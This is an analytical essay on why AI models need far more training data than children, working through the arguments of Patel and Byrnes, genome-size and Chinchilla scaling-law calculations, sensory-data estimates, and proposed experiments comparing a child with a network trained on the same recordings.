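Patel and Byrnes both think the gap between the amounts of data used by children and by AI models is too large to close by scaling up current methods. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, and Byrnes expects someone to discover a much better learning algorithm.

One objection is that people also see, hear and touch the world, which Patel estimates gives them tens or hundreds of billions of tokens in total by adulthood. He replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this data and are just as intelligent. Byrnes similarly argues that blind and deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly, even though vision provides over 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5 per cent. He was quoting these figures from memory.

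This is good evidence that human intelligence does not depend on huge amounts of visual data. It does not show that people need little experience overall, because a blind child still touches things, moves around and talks to people, and an hour of conversation may teach more than an hour of looking at a wall. It also does not show whether the human advantage comes from a better learning method or a better innate prior, since blind children inherit human brains too. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and signed conversation is also language input.

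Another objection is that evolution did our pretraining for us. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or 2 bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. Only 1 or 2 per cent of it codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times as much as the whole genome. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning, and that the brain's equivalent of trained weights forms during life.

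The calculation shows that the genome is too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain, but it could still encode a strong prior. A few lines of code can specify convolution, which can reduce the number of examples a network needs by millions. Even the hardest task in Boopathy's comparison, learning handwritten characters from one example each, required fewer than 2,000 bits of bias within the space of trained networks, and the genome holds 6 billion bits. We therefore cannot infer from the genome's size how much of human efficiency is innate.

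Patel's third argument is about skills that models learn after pretraining. By then, pretraining should have made up for the head start that evolution gives people, yet companies still pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. Someone who can already program does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

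It is fairer to compare how people and AI models learn a new skill after both have had a broad education. However, the amount of data companies buy doesn't show how much a model needs, because even a small improvement is worth paying for when a model serves millions of users. The same models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, through in-context learning. To measure the difference in how many examples people and models need, researchers would have to teach both the same new skill and record how well each performs after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples.

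### Would a bigger model need less data?

Large models learn more from each token than small ones. The human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel estimates that current leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models might learn from as little data as children do simply by being made larger.

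Patel answers with a *scaling law*, a formula for how a language model's error falls as it gets more parameters and data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel gives only the result of his calculation, but it follows in four steps:

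1. Training takes computation in proportion to N × D. At the best balance for a fixed amount of computation, a model with 1 per cent more parameters and 1 per cent less data has the same error. This means that α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, so the parameter term is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term.
2. The two terms together are therefore 1.82 times the data term.
3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total error.
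4. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

A later correction by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, reduces the factor to about 7, so Patel's "factor of about ten" is slightly too high. Even with unlimited parameters, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would still need about 3.5 trillion, more than 17,000 times an adult's 200 million words. With only twenty times as many parameters, to match 100 trillion synapses, the number of tokens needed would fall by a factor of about 4.5.

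The result depends on the starting balance between parameters and data. Companies often train models on more data than is recommended for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If the parameter term is twice the data term, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed about 50-fold, which is still far less than the gap. Patel says other constants would not change the nature of the result, and this is true for exponents near the measured ones. But if both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be about a thousandfold.

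Readers raised a more serious problem in the comments on Dwarkesh Patel's essay. The formula predicts error on the next token, and people are much worse at predicting the next token than language models are. We therefore cannot use the curve to work out how much data a model would need to match a person. A small fall in error might also greatly improve some skills, including learning from a few examples. If success means equal prediction error, the calculation is strong evidence that enlarging current models, with everything else unchanged, would not close the gap. It does not show how much data a very large model would need to reason or learn as well as a person.

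### The case for unequal starting points

Frank suggests that the gap may come from children's existing concepts, their use of several senses and their conversations with other people. Researchers who think current methods are basically adequate also point to the brain's size and its ability to practise from memory. They think most of the very large ratios come from comparing an experienced person with a network that starts from random weights.

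Experience clearly matters, since people took over ten times as long to finish a simple video game when researchers removed its familiar cues. Tenenbaum goes further, saying in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that "humans are intelligent from the start". Neither the experiment nor his claim shows how much data people need to learn what they are not born with.

Sensory input is harder to measure, because the result depends on the unit. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. By this estimate, a four-year-old has received about 1,150 terabytes of visual data, 57 times the 20 terabytes of text in a large training set. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest a rate of about 10 bits per fibre per second, rather than 10 bytes. At that rate, and allowing for the overlap between the two eyes,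 a 12-year-old would have received about 300 terabytes. This is still about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens, which is around 20 terabytes at 4 bits per token.

At the same 4 bits per token, the child's 300 terabytes would equal 600 trillion tokens. Patel's figure for all the senses up to adulthood is at least hundreds of times smaller. Depending on the estimate, children receive either far less data than models or far more. The estimates conflict because a nerve signal contains a lot of repetition, and nobody knows how much of the signal is useful for learning. An experiment that removes the visual data from a model's training could show how much that model gains from it, but better measurements of the eye will not settle which estimate is right.

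Network size may matter most for driving. The network in a Tesla has to fit in 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, roughly one for every 3,000 synapses in the brain. A small network might need far more miles than a large one to reach the same standard, or might never reach it. Byrnes does not accept this explanation. He says that if any existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after years of other experience, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. One of his critics gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than 30 hours.

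Byrnes grants that it is coherent to see the brain as simply an enormous network, but he rejects this view because brains differ from language models in other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences are real, but we can't tell from them which one reduces the amount of data needed.

### Practice in the head

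A learner can also save data by reusing old experience or imagining new experience. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly on some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on *Private Eye*, where people score about 70,000. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play by practising entirely inside its own simulation. Training a language model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on the same total amount of new text.

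Byrnes doubts that this makes the comparison with people any fairer. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says he would still consider the 40 million important even if someone showed that the program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest. A person replaying a memory is also not paying attention to anything else, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

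Part of this disagreement is about whether to count imagined attempts as well as real ones. Real attempts are the right measure for a robot, because they may break it and imagined ones won't. To find out whether the brain has a better learning rule, researchers should count both. Raviv's networks show that the amount of speech a child hears can be enough for learning word forms if it is repeated, but they don't show that children repeat it 25 times.

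### A comparison that would help

Children and deployed models differ in prior, data and hardware, so a better comparison would give a child and a model the same sensory record and then the same new task.

Much of the data needed to compare a child with a network already exists. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes about 1.18 million hours of audio and video of 17 infants in 15 homes. Researchers could train a network from random weights using only the recordings made around one child. When the child was three, an experimenter would show the child and the network the same unfamiliar toys, call one a "fep", as in Xu and Tenenbaum's study, and ask which others were feps. The experiment would measure how many labelled examples each needed to learn the category.

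If the child needed fewer examples than the network, the difference in the amount of recorded data could not explain her advantage. It could still come from an innate prior, a better learning rule, a larger brain or experience that the cameras missed. Researchers cannot change these in the child, but they can change the network one step at a time by making it larger, allowing more replay, building in a bias or first training it on artificial data. A change that closed the gap could plausibly explain the child's advantage, but it would not prove that her brain works the same way. If none of these changes helped, alone or together, the case for a missing principle would be stronger.

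The records would not match the child's experience perfectly, because cameras in a room do not capture the child's own view and record nothing of touch or taste. A child also chooses where to look, drops things to see what happens and gets answers to her questions, while the network can only learn from what the cameras recorded. A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them, so some of the child's advantage might come from making these choices. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing two identical networks in a simulated home, one that acts and one that only receives the first one's recordings.

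A second test, based on Byrnes's claim about driving, would give a general learning program years of varied experience without any driving, and then 30 hours of practice in a realistic simulator. Its network could be as large as necessary, since it would not have to fit into a car. If the program then drove as well as a new human driver, that would prove Byrnes wrong about existing algorithms. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might still be too small or its earlier experience too unlike a teenager's.
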